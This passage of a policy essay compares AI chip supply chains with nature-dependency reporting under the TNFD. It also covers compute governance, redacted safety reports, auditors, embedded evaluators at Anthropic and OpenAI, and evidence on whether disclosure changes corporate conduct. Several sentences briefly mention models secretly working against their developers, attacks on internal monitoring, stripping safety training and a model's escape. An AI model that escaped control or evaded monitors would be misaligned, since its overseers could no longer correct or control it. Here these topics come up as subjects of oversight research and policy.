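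The two kinds of supply are more alike in how a failure spreads. *The Economics of Biodiversity*, a Royal Society page about the Review, explains that many of nature's regulating services depend on one another, so severe damage to one threatens the rest. AI chips have the same weakness, because each needs a processor, memory and a package. If suppliers can provide 100 processors, 100 packages and enough memory for 60 chips, the result is

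min(100, 100, 60) = 60 chips

and 40 processors sit in a warehouse.

An input's price is a poor guide to how much harm its loss would do, as Ford found with its cheap parts. The same is true of nature. Dasgupta cites an estimate that pollinators contribute £510 million to £690 million a year to British farming, about 5 per cent of agricultural output and 0.03 per cent of GDP, but warns against concluding that they hardly matter.

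AI supply chains and ecosystems differ most in their ability to recover when losses are extreme. People can rebuild a chip factory in about four years, but they can't bring back an extinct species. Dasgupta considers some losses short of extinction irretrievable too, such as the storm protection that villages lose when a company clears a nearby mangrove forest for shrimp farms.

Between the extremes, nature can recover more easily than a supply chain. Dasgupta points out that investing in nature can mean just waiting, because a wetland or a fish stock may renew itself if people leave it alone. An abandoned chip factory deteriorates as its machines age and its engineers find other jobs. It can be rebuilt only while someone still makes the equipment. EUV machines took several decades to develop, about as long as the cod ban lasted, though ASML's successors would probably be faster because they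 would have its drawings and former staff to work from.

### Who reads the report

Disclosing an AI developer's dependencies can make them easier to exploit, whereas a company's report that a forest is fragile doesn't weaken the forest. A rival government that reads which of the developer's suppliers has no substitute learns where to apply pressure. Sastry and colleagues write that spies regularly target the semiconductor industry, and that anything companies tell a regulator can leak to competitors or hostile states.

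This contrast is weaker than it looks, because people also read and act on reports about nature. After scientists described a Chinese gecko, *Goniurosaurus luii*, in 1999, collectors paid up to $2,000 for one, and hunters wiped it out at the site where it was first found. Many biologists now withhold the exact locations of rare species.

An adversary can learn that TSMC and ASML are important without a developer's report, so the report would be useful to it mainly for company-specific details, such as how many weeks of spare parts the developer has or which site could not be replaced. Publishing a shortage can also help relieve it. A memory maker that sees several developers report the same shortage may decide to build a plant.

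### Whether less dependence is better

People who want to protect nature broadly agree that there should be less damage to it, even when they disagree about why. Dasgupta mostly values biodiversity for what it does for humans, and he accepts that many people find this limited or even repugnant. He defends it as a cautious starting point, since anything worth protecting for human reasons is even more worth protecting if it is also sacred or valuable in itself. Some ecological economists reject the Dasgupta Review's whole approach because they think treating nature as an asset leaves economic growth unquestioned, but they also want less damage. Companies that report on nature can therefore generally treat less damage as progress, though there are exceptions, such as the eradication of smallpox.

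Nobody values a chip factory for its own sake, and some researchers want the world to go on depending on very few of them. Their argument comes largely from Sastry and colleagues, who compare the things that developers need to build an AI model. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and once someone has published them, a government can't get them back. Computing power differs in four ways:

- Detectability: training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which is hard to hide.
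- Excludability: whoever has a chip can stop others from using it.
- Quantifiability: officials can count chips and measure what they can do.
- Concentration: a few companies control several stages of production.

Governments could use these properties to find out who is training powerful models, influence who gets computing power, and enforce rules. For instance, cloud companies could report very large training runs, and an international registry could track chips. A more drastic idea is a chip that stops working unless a regulator renews its licence. Sastry and colleagues call such enforcement methods speculative, and they disagree among themselves about which of their proposals would be desirable.

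*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further and calls the concentrated chip supply a "governance asset" that governments should preserve. Barnett argues that training a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a finished model can run on a few. If governments ever want to restrain AI development, they will therefore find it much easier to do so before a dangerous model exists. For that they need to know where new chips go, which is easier when the chips all come from a handful of factories.

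A developer that can easily be cut off from its suppliers faces a supply risk, but the same dependence gives governments a means of control. Whether reducing that dependence is good therefore depends on how much the control is worth, and there are serious doubts about its value.

One doubt is whether the control will last. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. For a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today, three years of such progress would give

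10²⁶ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ ÷ 60³ ≈ 4.6 × 10²⁰ operations

The larger number would still take 1,000 H100 chips more than three months, while a single H100 could finish the smaller one in about 13 days. The high estimate would be very hard to sustain for three years, but the range shows how little anyone knows about when chip controls would stop working. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still need the most computing power, so governments could keep monitoring the frontier while older capabilities spread.

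Other developments weaken the control. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that developers may learn to split training across many sites, which would make it harder to detect and shut down, though in their view export controls would remain relevant. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing power of the original training. Sastry and colleagues mention researchers who removed the safety training from one of Meta's open models with a single chip and $200.

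Researchers also disagree about how long the supply will stay concentrated. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares chips with nuclear technology, where each good controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one manufacturer, and according to the paper this is unlikely to change soon because the industry took decades and trillions of dollars to build. Mulani (2025), in *An Evolving AI Supply Chain*, expects the chain to spread across more countries over the next decade and notes that China has made significant progress despite American restrictions. Both can be right, since new cloud companies and chip designers are appearing much faster than new makers of EUV machines. But whenever a government cuts off other countries' access to chips, it gives them another reason to build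 their own.

The other doubt is about who benefits. Participants in the workshop behind *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (2026) wanted stronger action against cartels and wider sharing of chip expertise, because poorer and smaller countries can't take part in AI without access to the hardware. The paper argues that a sustainable supply chain can't exist under a monopoly. Sastry and colleagues themselves acknowledge that control over computing power could "prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes". *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) takes a middle position, treating concentrated manufacturing as inevitable and potentially useful for checking compliance, provided that several countries share control and outsiders can audit it.

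A developer can often make its chip supply more secure without greatly reducing government oversight. If it moves from one foundry to two, and both are in countries that accept inspections, officials have two factories to watch instead of one. At a minimum, Barnett wants chipmaking equipment to go only to countries likely to cooperate with a future inspection regime. Oversight weakens more if factories open where inspectors can't go, or if chips end up with thousands of small owners. A three-month stockpile of chips protects a developer against an interruption, but Barnett worries that governments could hoard unmonitored chips before a ban, and an unregistered private stockpile would raise a similar concern.

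A disclosure framework can leave open whether governments should have this power. Developers should report how concentrated their supply is, but the framework should not treat every reduction in concentration as an improvement.

### Water, minerals and land

Chip factories and data centres also depend directly on nature, so AI supply chains and ecological dependencies partly overlap. In 2021, for example, a drought in Taiwan threatened the water supply to its chip factories. This illustrates the Dasgupta Review's central claim that economies are embedded in nature rather than external to it.

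No typhoon made landfall on Taiwan in 2020, and by the following spring the island was in its worst drought in more than fifty years. The government told industrial users to cut back on water. It also stopped irrigation on about 74,000 hectares, roughly a fifth of Taiwan's irrigated farmland, and compensated the farmers. Chipmakers hired tanker trucks to bring in more water and kept their factories running.

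A developer that looked only at its deliveries would have had almost nothing to report. Under the TNFD's approach, it would have had to consider that its chips came from factories competing with farmers for water, and that its supply depended on the government continuing to favour the factories. The case also blurs several differences between depending on nature and depending on chips. Rain has no seller and the shortage had a natural cause, but officials decided who got the water, and the farmers lost their supply because of that decision.

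Mineral supplies face a similar mix of natural and political risks. Mulani reports that the production and processing of many critical minerals are highly concentrated, particularly in China. In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use, and suspended the ban 11 months later. In September 2024 Hurricane Helene stopped production for some weeks around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, the main source of the very pure quartz in which manufacturers melt silicon for chips.

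Data centres take up land and often use water for cooling, and the power plants that supply them may need both. A developer can apply the TNFD's recommendations unchanged to these sites, including the ones it leases.

The calculation for a shared factory needs more care. Suppose a foundry uses 100 million cubic metres of water a year and 3 per cent of its production goes to one developer. The developer's share of the impact is

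0.03 × 100 million = 3 million cubic metres

An AI developer's dependence on a foundry's water can't be scaled down to the 3 million cubic metres that are its share, because the foundry couldn't operate on that amount. If a drought closed the foundry, the developer would lose all the chips it gets there. The developer should therefore report its share of the water as an impact and the foundry's entire water need as a dependency.

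### Which parts of the TNFD to keep

A developer would need to report on its commercial suppliers and its use of nature separately, because the TNFD fits them differently.

| Part of the TNFD | For chips, cloud and power | For water, land and minerals |
|---|---|---|
| Four pillars, from governance to metrics and targets | Keep | Keep |
| Dependencies and impacts reported alongside risks and opportunities | Keep | Keep |
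| Locations | Alter: add the governments that could stop each supply | Keep |
| Value chain | Alter: say which suppliers refused to give information or let the developer publish it | Keep |
| Scenarios | Alter: include a sudden ban and a ban that never ends | Keep, with drought and storms at suppliers' sites |
| Metrics | Alter: use concentration and replacement time | Keep |
| Targets | Alter: aim to survive longer outages, without assuming that more suppliers are always better | Keep |
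| Condition of ecosystems, and their restoration | Drop | Keep |
| Engagement with Indigenous peoples and local communities | Drop for purchase contracts | Keep for mines, factories, data centres and power plants |

Few items are dropped entirely, and each is still listed in the right-hand column. Ecosystem condition has no counterpart in a chip contract, because delivering 90 per cent of an order doesn't make a supplier less able to fill next year's, whereas overfishing a sea reduces future catches. Community engagement has little relevance when a developer renews a cloud contract, but it matters a great deal when the cloud company builds a data centre beside someone's well.

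The change to targets is likely to be the most controversial. Few readers will object if a company that reports on nature promises to use less water in dry regions, but a developer that promises to halve its reliance on TSMC might make its own supply safer while moving production beyond the reach of inspectors. Alongside any such target, the developer should publish which countries the new supply would come from and whether their governments track where advanced chips go.

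## Confidentiality, auditing and enforcement

The more precisely a developer reports a weakness, the more the report helps both the people who want to fix it and the people who want to exploit it. An attacker can use the exact prompt that defeats a biology filter until the developer repairs the filter. Rivals could copy a disclosed training method, or speed up their own work if they knew how much computing power the next model will get. A hostile government could use a list of data centres to choose targets.

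Anthropic itself gives the first two of these reasons. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company says it can't publish everything about its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. These are good reasons, but a company with something to hide would give the same ones.

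### Who sees what

A framework can ease the conflict by giving different readers different amounts of detail, which Kolt and colleagues call differential disclosure. In their example, an incident report describes the hazardous use of a model but leaves out its architecture, training methods, compute and data. The table sorts six items among the public, accredited evaluators and a regulator, and the regulator can see everything the other two see.

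| Item | Who sees it in full | What the public learns | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capability result, such as a score on a hacking test | The public, apart from the test's tasks | The score, the threshold and the reasoning | A score doesn't teach anyone to hack |
| A supplier's share of computing capacity | The public | The name and the percentage | Rivals can already guess much of it |
| A safeguard weakness | Accredited evaluators | What it was and how long it lasted, once the developer has fixed it | Attackers could use it in the meantime |
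| The logs of an incident | Accredited evaluators | A written account | Logs can contain victims' data and the steps of the attack |
| Compute planned for the next training run | The regulator only | The figure, after the model's release | Rivals might race to match it |
| The location of a spare site | The regulator only | Whether one exists and how much work it could take over | An attacker could plan to hit both sites at once |

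Kolt and colleagues propose keeping the identities of a developer's cloud providers from the public, which made more sense in 2024, before Anthropic's prospectus named its suppliers. The set of information disclosed only to the regulator should stay small, because no one else can spot mistakes in it.

Evaluators shouldn't see everything, because they may work for several developers. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from evaluators for fear of leaks. Hackers may also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Officials can leak too, so Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers share details of dangerous abilities with only some government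 agencies.

When disclosure would reveal a weakness that is still open, it is often best to delay publication. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Announcing the gap while it was open would have alerted all of them to it. But the public did not learn of it until about four months after it closed. A framework could set a shorter limit and require immediate notice to the regulator.

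### Does redaction hide failures?

Critics of redaction object that companies will use it to hide their failures. Outside evaluators' reports have the same problem when the developer controls their publication. METR (2026) began its summary of tests on GPT-5.6 Sol by warning that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Even an honest redaction can hide a failure, because what a developer considers a trade secret may also be evidence of risk.

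The best answer to concerns about redactions is to have an outsider read the full report and tell the public whether the redactions matter, though readers still can't see the missing text. METR did this with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, judging the redactions on four criteria, including their scope. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies withheld nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it.

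This kind of access hasn't stopped METR from criticising the companies. For its review of Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated AI research, METR read five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR then published its view that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion.

An evaluator must be free to object publicly to a redaction. Under Anthropic's newest agreement with METR, the company can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. SB 53 has a weaker safeguard, which requires a developer that redacts a document it must publish to describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the unredacted version for five years. A framework could also give each redaction an expiry date, after which the company must justify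 it again or publish the text.

### Who audits, and against what

Illinois is the first of the three states to require regular audits of frontier developers. California nearly did so in 2024. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed that year, would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits, and that SB 53 was a compromise based on transparency.

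From 1 January 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year, according to the National Law Review. A company that becomes a large developer after that date has 90 days to hire one. The auditor must have proven expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict of interest. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and judge whether the developer substantially complies with the act. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the report and send both to the state.

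The weak point of an Illinois audit is that the auditor will compare the developer's conduct with an act that leaves much of the content to the developer's own safety framework. A financial auditor, by contrast, compares a company's accounts with detailed rules that the company did not write. An AI company that promises one easy test and runs it could pass. Better tests are also hard to find. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure results are informative about a model outside the settings in which evaluators tested it. An audit can therefore show that a developer did what it promised without establishing whether the model is safe.

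In September 2026 California enacted two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 sets up a system of independent verification organisations to assess AI for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Governor Newsom's executive order of 18 September speeds up both. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the criteria for verification organisations are due by 1 May 2027 and key work on the registry by 1 December 2027. In the order, Newsom also asked experts whether to mandate outside verification of developers' safety filings, which SB 53 doesn't require.

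An auditor also needs enough access to find what a developer has missed or hidden. The EU's Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that it doesn't define the term. They propose a common classification of types and levels of access, because evaluators often get too little information and time.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 internal incident records and has wrongly classified 5 per cent of them as harmless. An auditor who picks 60 records at random will find at least one of the errors with a probability of about

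1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95 per cent

If the developer picks the 60 records, the probability could be zero. The right to choose the sample can matter more than its size.

### The embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, with access comparable to an employee's and the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly made the same pledge. Reuters reported that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic's position appeared to have softened by 8 October. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

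Anthropic has since gone further than OpenAI. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The METR employees can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, and Anthropic can't veto their findings. Its other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

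OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
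- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that these short projects fall well short of Altman's pledge. Evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. Apollo can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may report a refusal to confirm. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is close to what an Illinois auditor will have to do from 2028.

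The work published since the pledges is useful but limited. METR's log lists reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. It also records that one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

Anthropic compares its arrangement for embedded evaluators with the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. But those examiners work for the state and banks can't choose them, whereas developers choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. Anthropic will pay Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has argued against such ties in an open letter. METR avoids most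 of this problem because, according to its *Featured Research*, it takes no payment for its evaluations, although developers provide access and tokens.

Even unpaid evaluators want developers to invite them back. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. California's expert panel has suggested that state officials could assign evaluations to auditors. This would remove much of the pressure, but the state would need enough qualified auditors to choose from, and few exist now.

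### Nobody audits the supply chain

None of these arrangements checks a developer's claims about its suppliers. The Illinois audits cover an act about catastrophic risk, and the embedded evaluators study models and safeguards. California's panel wants developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, but that figure would not show how they would replace their chips. A publicly listed developer's financial auditor checks the purchase commitments in the company's accounts, but not a claim that the company could replace a third of its lost capacity in three months.

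Accountants could do much of the missing audit work. They could read the contracts, recalculate the concentration index for each layer, and ask suppliers to confirm delivery dates and notice periods in writing, as they already ask banks to confirm balances. Engineers would have to test whether the developer can switch chips, for example by moving a real workload to another supplier's hardware for a day and measuring how much slower it runs. Some supply contracts would need a new clause that lets an auditor read them.

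### What gives a framework force

Reputational damage is the only sanction available to every framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, partly for its relatively strong transparency, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. A bad grade may embarrass a company that markets itself as careful, but it matters less to one that competes on price or openness.

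Stock exchanges and listing regulators can go further. From 2021, UK listing rules required many listed companies to say whether they had reported in line with the TCFD and to explain any gaps. If Anthropic's exchange adopted a similar rule for AI, the rule would now cover Anthropic but not developers that stayed private.

Developers can already be liable for false statements. Investors who buy shares in a US public offering can sue over a material misstatement in the prospectus, generally without proving that the company meant to deceive them. SB 53 and the Illinois act also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Such liability can make reports vaguer, because a lawyer will prefer "we take extensive precautions" to a figure that might turn out to be wrong. The safe harbour that Kolt and colleagues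 propose would help, because a developer could report a failure honestly without giving claimants a new reason to sue.

The fines in the state laws are small for companies of this size. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53. Illinois allows the same for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. At the rate of $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI $1 million for about 14 minutes of computing. A fine F deters concealment, if money is all that matters, only when

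q × F > G

where q is the chance of getting caught and G is what the company gains by hiding the problem. If honesty would cost $20 million in delays and the chance of getting caught is one in two, the fine has to exceed $40 million. The EU AI Act comes closer, with fines for developers of general-purpose models of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3 per cent is $1.5 billion.

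The Illinois act prohibits retaliation against covered employees who report serious AI risks or violations, and requires large developers to set up anonymous internal reporting channels. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical incidents when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It does not protect outside evaluators who make such reports.

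The omission could matter. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive company information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them believe they were fired because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to speak to evaluators. California's panel recommends extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. A framework should also protect employees who disclose information to accredited evaluators.

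### Promises and laws

A developer can withdraw a voluntary commitment whenever it wants. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Readers who had relied on the old pledge had no way to enforce it, though Anthropic might reasonably argue that stopping alone would only let a less careful company take the lead.

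Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined for breaking its own published safety framework. It can still weaken the framework, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Because each added commitment is another it can be fined for breaking, a developer has an incentive to keep its framework short and vague unless the law sets minimum requirements for the content.

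In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia promised to monitor their systems' abilities and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". No court can enforce the accord, and its wording is easy to satisfy. thezvi notes that OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

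Two proposals would go further than the state laws now in force, and they differ most over who can stop a model. Anthropic has shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. The early, private text, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would require regular reviews by evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce. California's recommendations, dated 16 November and presented by Newsom on the 18th, would have the state set baseline standards and license the organisations that test developers against them.

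| | Anthropic's draft bill | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Regular reviews by registered evaluators | Testing by licensed organisations throughout training, development and deployment |
| What the government hears | Evaluators report an imminent listed risk within 72 hours | Evaluators give regulators unredacted findings; developers report critical incidents within 48 hours |
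| Power to stop a model | Commerce must persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C. | State officials can order an immediate halt, which the developer can then challenge in court |
| Ground for stopping it | A near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control |
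| State laws | Overrides some of them | Strengthens California's |

According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's framework for the bill would apply to developers of very large models that have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover well-funded laboratories without sales, which escape the full duties under the state laws. The bill would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, which is in Anthropic's interest after the government restrictions of June 2026.

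Going to a judge first protects companies and their customers from a mistaken or political order, but it could take too long if a model were already spreading through other people's computers. California's proposal would let officials act first. To limit the damage from mistakes, they would have to use the least restrictive measure that works, lift the order once the danger had passed and investigate afterwards, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Acting first is better in an emergency measured in hours, provided the court hearing follows within days.

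The California panel's proposals would also go well beyond disclosure by letting the state cap the use of AI systems in designing their own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). All of the proposals require legislation, which state lawmakers can introduce from 7 December. In Congress, several bipartisan bills would require audits and incident reports, but Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie notes that none has become law. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. If he wins, lawsuits may become a greater threat to developers than the fines in SB 53.

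Governments can also withdraw disclosure requirements. The SEC adopted climate disclosure rules in March 2024, suspended them a month later while opponents challenged them in court, and stopped defending them in 2025. In May 2026 it proposed to rescind them. Companies that had prepared for the federal rules could still use the TCFD's list, and other countries could still write it into law, because neither depended on the SEC. AI disclosure could be more vulnerable to a federal reversal. A bill like Anthropic's would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If Congress passed such a bill and a later government stopped enforcing it, developers could have fewer duties in practice than they do today. A federal law should therefore set a minimum and let states require more.

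## Whether disclosure changes what companies do

A disclosure framework can fail because companies don't report, because their reports contain little useful information, or because companies report well but don't change what they do. Researchers know much more about the first two failures than about the third, since documents are easier to collect than evidence of how companies behave. Climate and mineral reporting have existed long enough to provide some evidence on all three.

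### Reports on climate and minerals

The TCFD's recommendations spread quickly for a voluntary list, but few companies followed all of them. The TCFD's last status report (2023) found that 58 per cent of companies had made at least five of the 11 disclosures for fiscal year 2022, up from 18 per cent in 2020, but only 4 per cent had made all 11. A year earlier, around 40 per cent had made at least five and 4 per cent had made all 11, according to the FSB (2022), the board that set up the TCFD. The share of companies making at least five had therefore grown, while the share making all 11 had not. The disclosures were also four times more likely to appear in sustainability and annual reports than in financial filings, according to ESG Today's *TCFD Report Finds Sharp Increase in Company Disclosure of Climate Risks*. A false statement in a financial filing usually carries more legal risk.

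A company can make many disclosures while revealing little. Bingler, Kraus and Leippold trained a language model, ClimateBERT, on more than 17,000 hand-labelled sentences about climate risk, then ran it on six years of annual reports from more than 800 companies that had endorsed the TCFD. Between 2017 and 2020, the amount of climate information rose by only about 1.9 percentage points. Most of the increase concerned governance and risk management, where a company can describe its committees and procedures. Outside energy and utilities, companies revealed very little about strategy or about metrics and targets, which investors need to estimate losses. The published paper, *Cheap talk and cherry-picking*, concludes that companies' support for the TCFD was mostly cheap talk.

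The study ends in 2020, so it misses the years in which the TCFD counted its largest gains. A larger follow-up, *Cheap Talk in Corporate Climate Commitments* (Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, 2024), covers the same period and measures how precise companies' commitments were in 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020. Companies in voluntary frameworks such as the TCFD were vaguer than others, according to a summary of the published version, *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*. This doesn't show that joining made them vaguer, because companies with an awkward record may be keener to join. Bingler and colleagues found that only targeted engagement, in which investors press particular companies, was associated with less cheap talk.

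Evidence from France hints that a legal duty works better than voluntary disclosure. France has required climate-risk reports from large financial institutions since 2016, and by 2020 French companies disclosed more than companies in other countries, especially on strategy and metrics. But France may differ from those countries in other ways that affect disclosure.

American companies have had a legal duty to report on the origins of certain minerals for over a decade, with disappointing results. An SEC rule under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires listed companies to investigate whether the tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold in their products came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours, where armed groups profit from mining. Companies learned quickly at first. GAO, the audit office of Congress, checks a sample of the filings each year, and found that the share of companies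 that couldn't tell after an initial inquiry whether their minerals might have come from the region fell from 67 per cent in 2014 to 29 per cent in 2020.

Companies that needed to investigate the source of their minerals further made no steady progress in identifying it. GAO (2016) found that 67 per cent of them could not confirm the source in 2015, and about 97 per cent could not determine whether the minerals had benefited armed groups, which the law was meant to reveal. GAO reported that the share unable to determine the source was 44 per cent in 2020, and its *Conflict Minerals* reports on the 2022 and 2023 filings put it at 53 per cent and 62 per cent. GAO words the question slightly differently from year to year, and its estimates can be off by up to 10 points, so the deterioration since 2020 may be smaller than it looks.

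Some companies don't file conflict-mineral reports. Kavanagh's *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* reports that filings fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, then rose in 2023. Companies must still file, but the SEC has relaxed enforcement of some of the investigation requirements, according to Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026).

A frontier developer that has to name the foundries behind its rented servers has a better chance of finding the answer than a company that has to trace its gold to the mine. Somebody in the supply chain always knows who made a chip, but smugglers can mix gold from many small mines, and after smelting nobody can tell the sources apart.

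### When conduct changed

The best evidence that disclosure can change conduct comes from British carbon reporting. Since October 2013, UK companies with listed shares have had to publish their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. The law didn't require them to emit less. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, compared these companies' emissions from 2009 to 2018 with those of listed companies in other EU countries. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

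effect = (change in UK companies) − (change in the others)

The law cut UK companies' emissions by an estimated 8 per cent or so, relative to the change at the other companies. For example, if UK companies had cut their emissions by 15 per cent and the others by 7 per cent, the estimated effect would be a cut of 8 percentage points. Emissions also fell relative to sales and production costs, so the companies hadn't simply shrunk. Their gross margins did not change significantly.

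The result is surprising because the law revealed little new information. Each large plant already filed verified emissions in a public EU register, and more than two thirds of the companies also reported voluntarily to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit. The law only required each company to add up its emissions and print the total where investors would see it. Downar and colleagues compare this to a pillory. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) studies the same law and attributes the cuts to pressure from large investors, competitors and the public.

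The size of the effect is uncertain. Jouvenot and Krueger put it at about 16 per cent, and Downar and colleagues had estimated 14 to 18 per cent in a 2020 working paper. All these figures concern one law, so they aren't independent confirmations. The law introduced other environmental reporting at the same time, and Britain began taxing the carbon from its power stations more heavily in April 2013, so any study of the period has to separate several causes. Some of the cuts may only have moved emissions elsewhere. A factory that closes its own power plant and buys electricity has lower direct emissions, even if the supplier burns the same fuel.

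In a second case, the Dodd-Frank Act also made listed mining companies put accidents and safety citations in their annual reports, though the government already published this information. Downar and colleagues cite research by Christensen and others that found the mines became safer. But Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Conflict Minerals Requirements Haven't Improved Peace in DRC, Report Says* summarises GAO's conclusion that the act's rule on conflict minerals has not improved peace and security in the Congo and has probably had no effect in the adjoining countries. People GAO consulted said the rule had raised international awareness of the problem, as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Conflict Minerals*.

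The difference probably lies in what the companies controlled. A mine owner can repair a tunnel and count the accidents, but a phone maker can't stop a militia and may not know which mine its tin came from. This fits the conditions Hombach and Sellhorn list, which Downar and colleagues use. Reporting tends to change what companies do when the standard is precise and enforced, the report makes something clearer to the public, the information matters to the company's value, and managers have the power and a reason to improve the reported figure.

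### What AI companies report

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports that US companies filed with the SEC. The share that listed AI among the risk factors rose from 4 per cent for 2020 to 43 per cent for 2024, when companies wrote an average of 2.7 sentences on AI risk. A close reading of 50 companies' statements found mostly legal and competitive risks, such as new regulation or rivals with better AI. Many statements were generic or did not say in detail what the company was doing about the risk.

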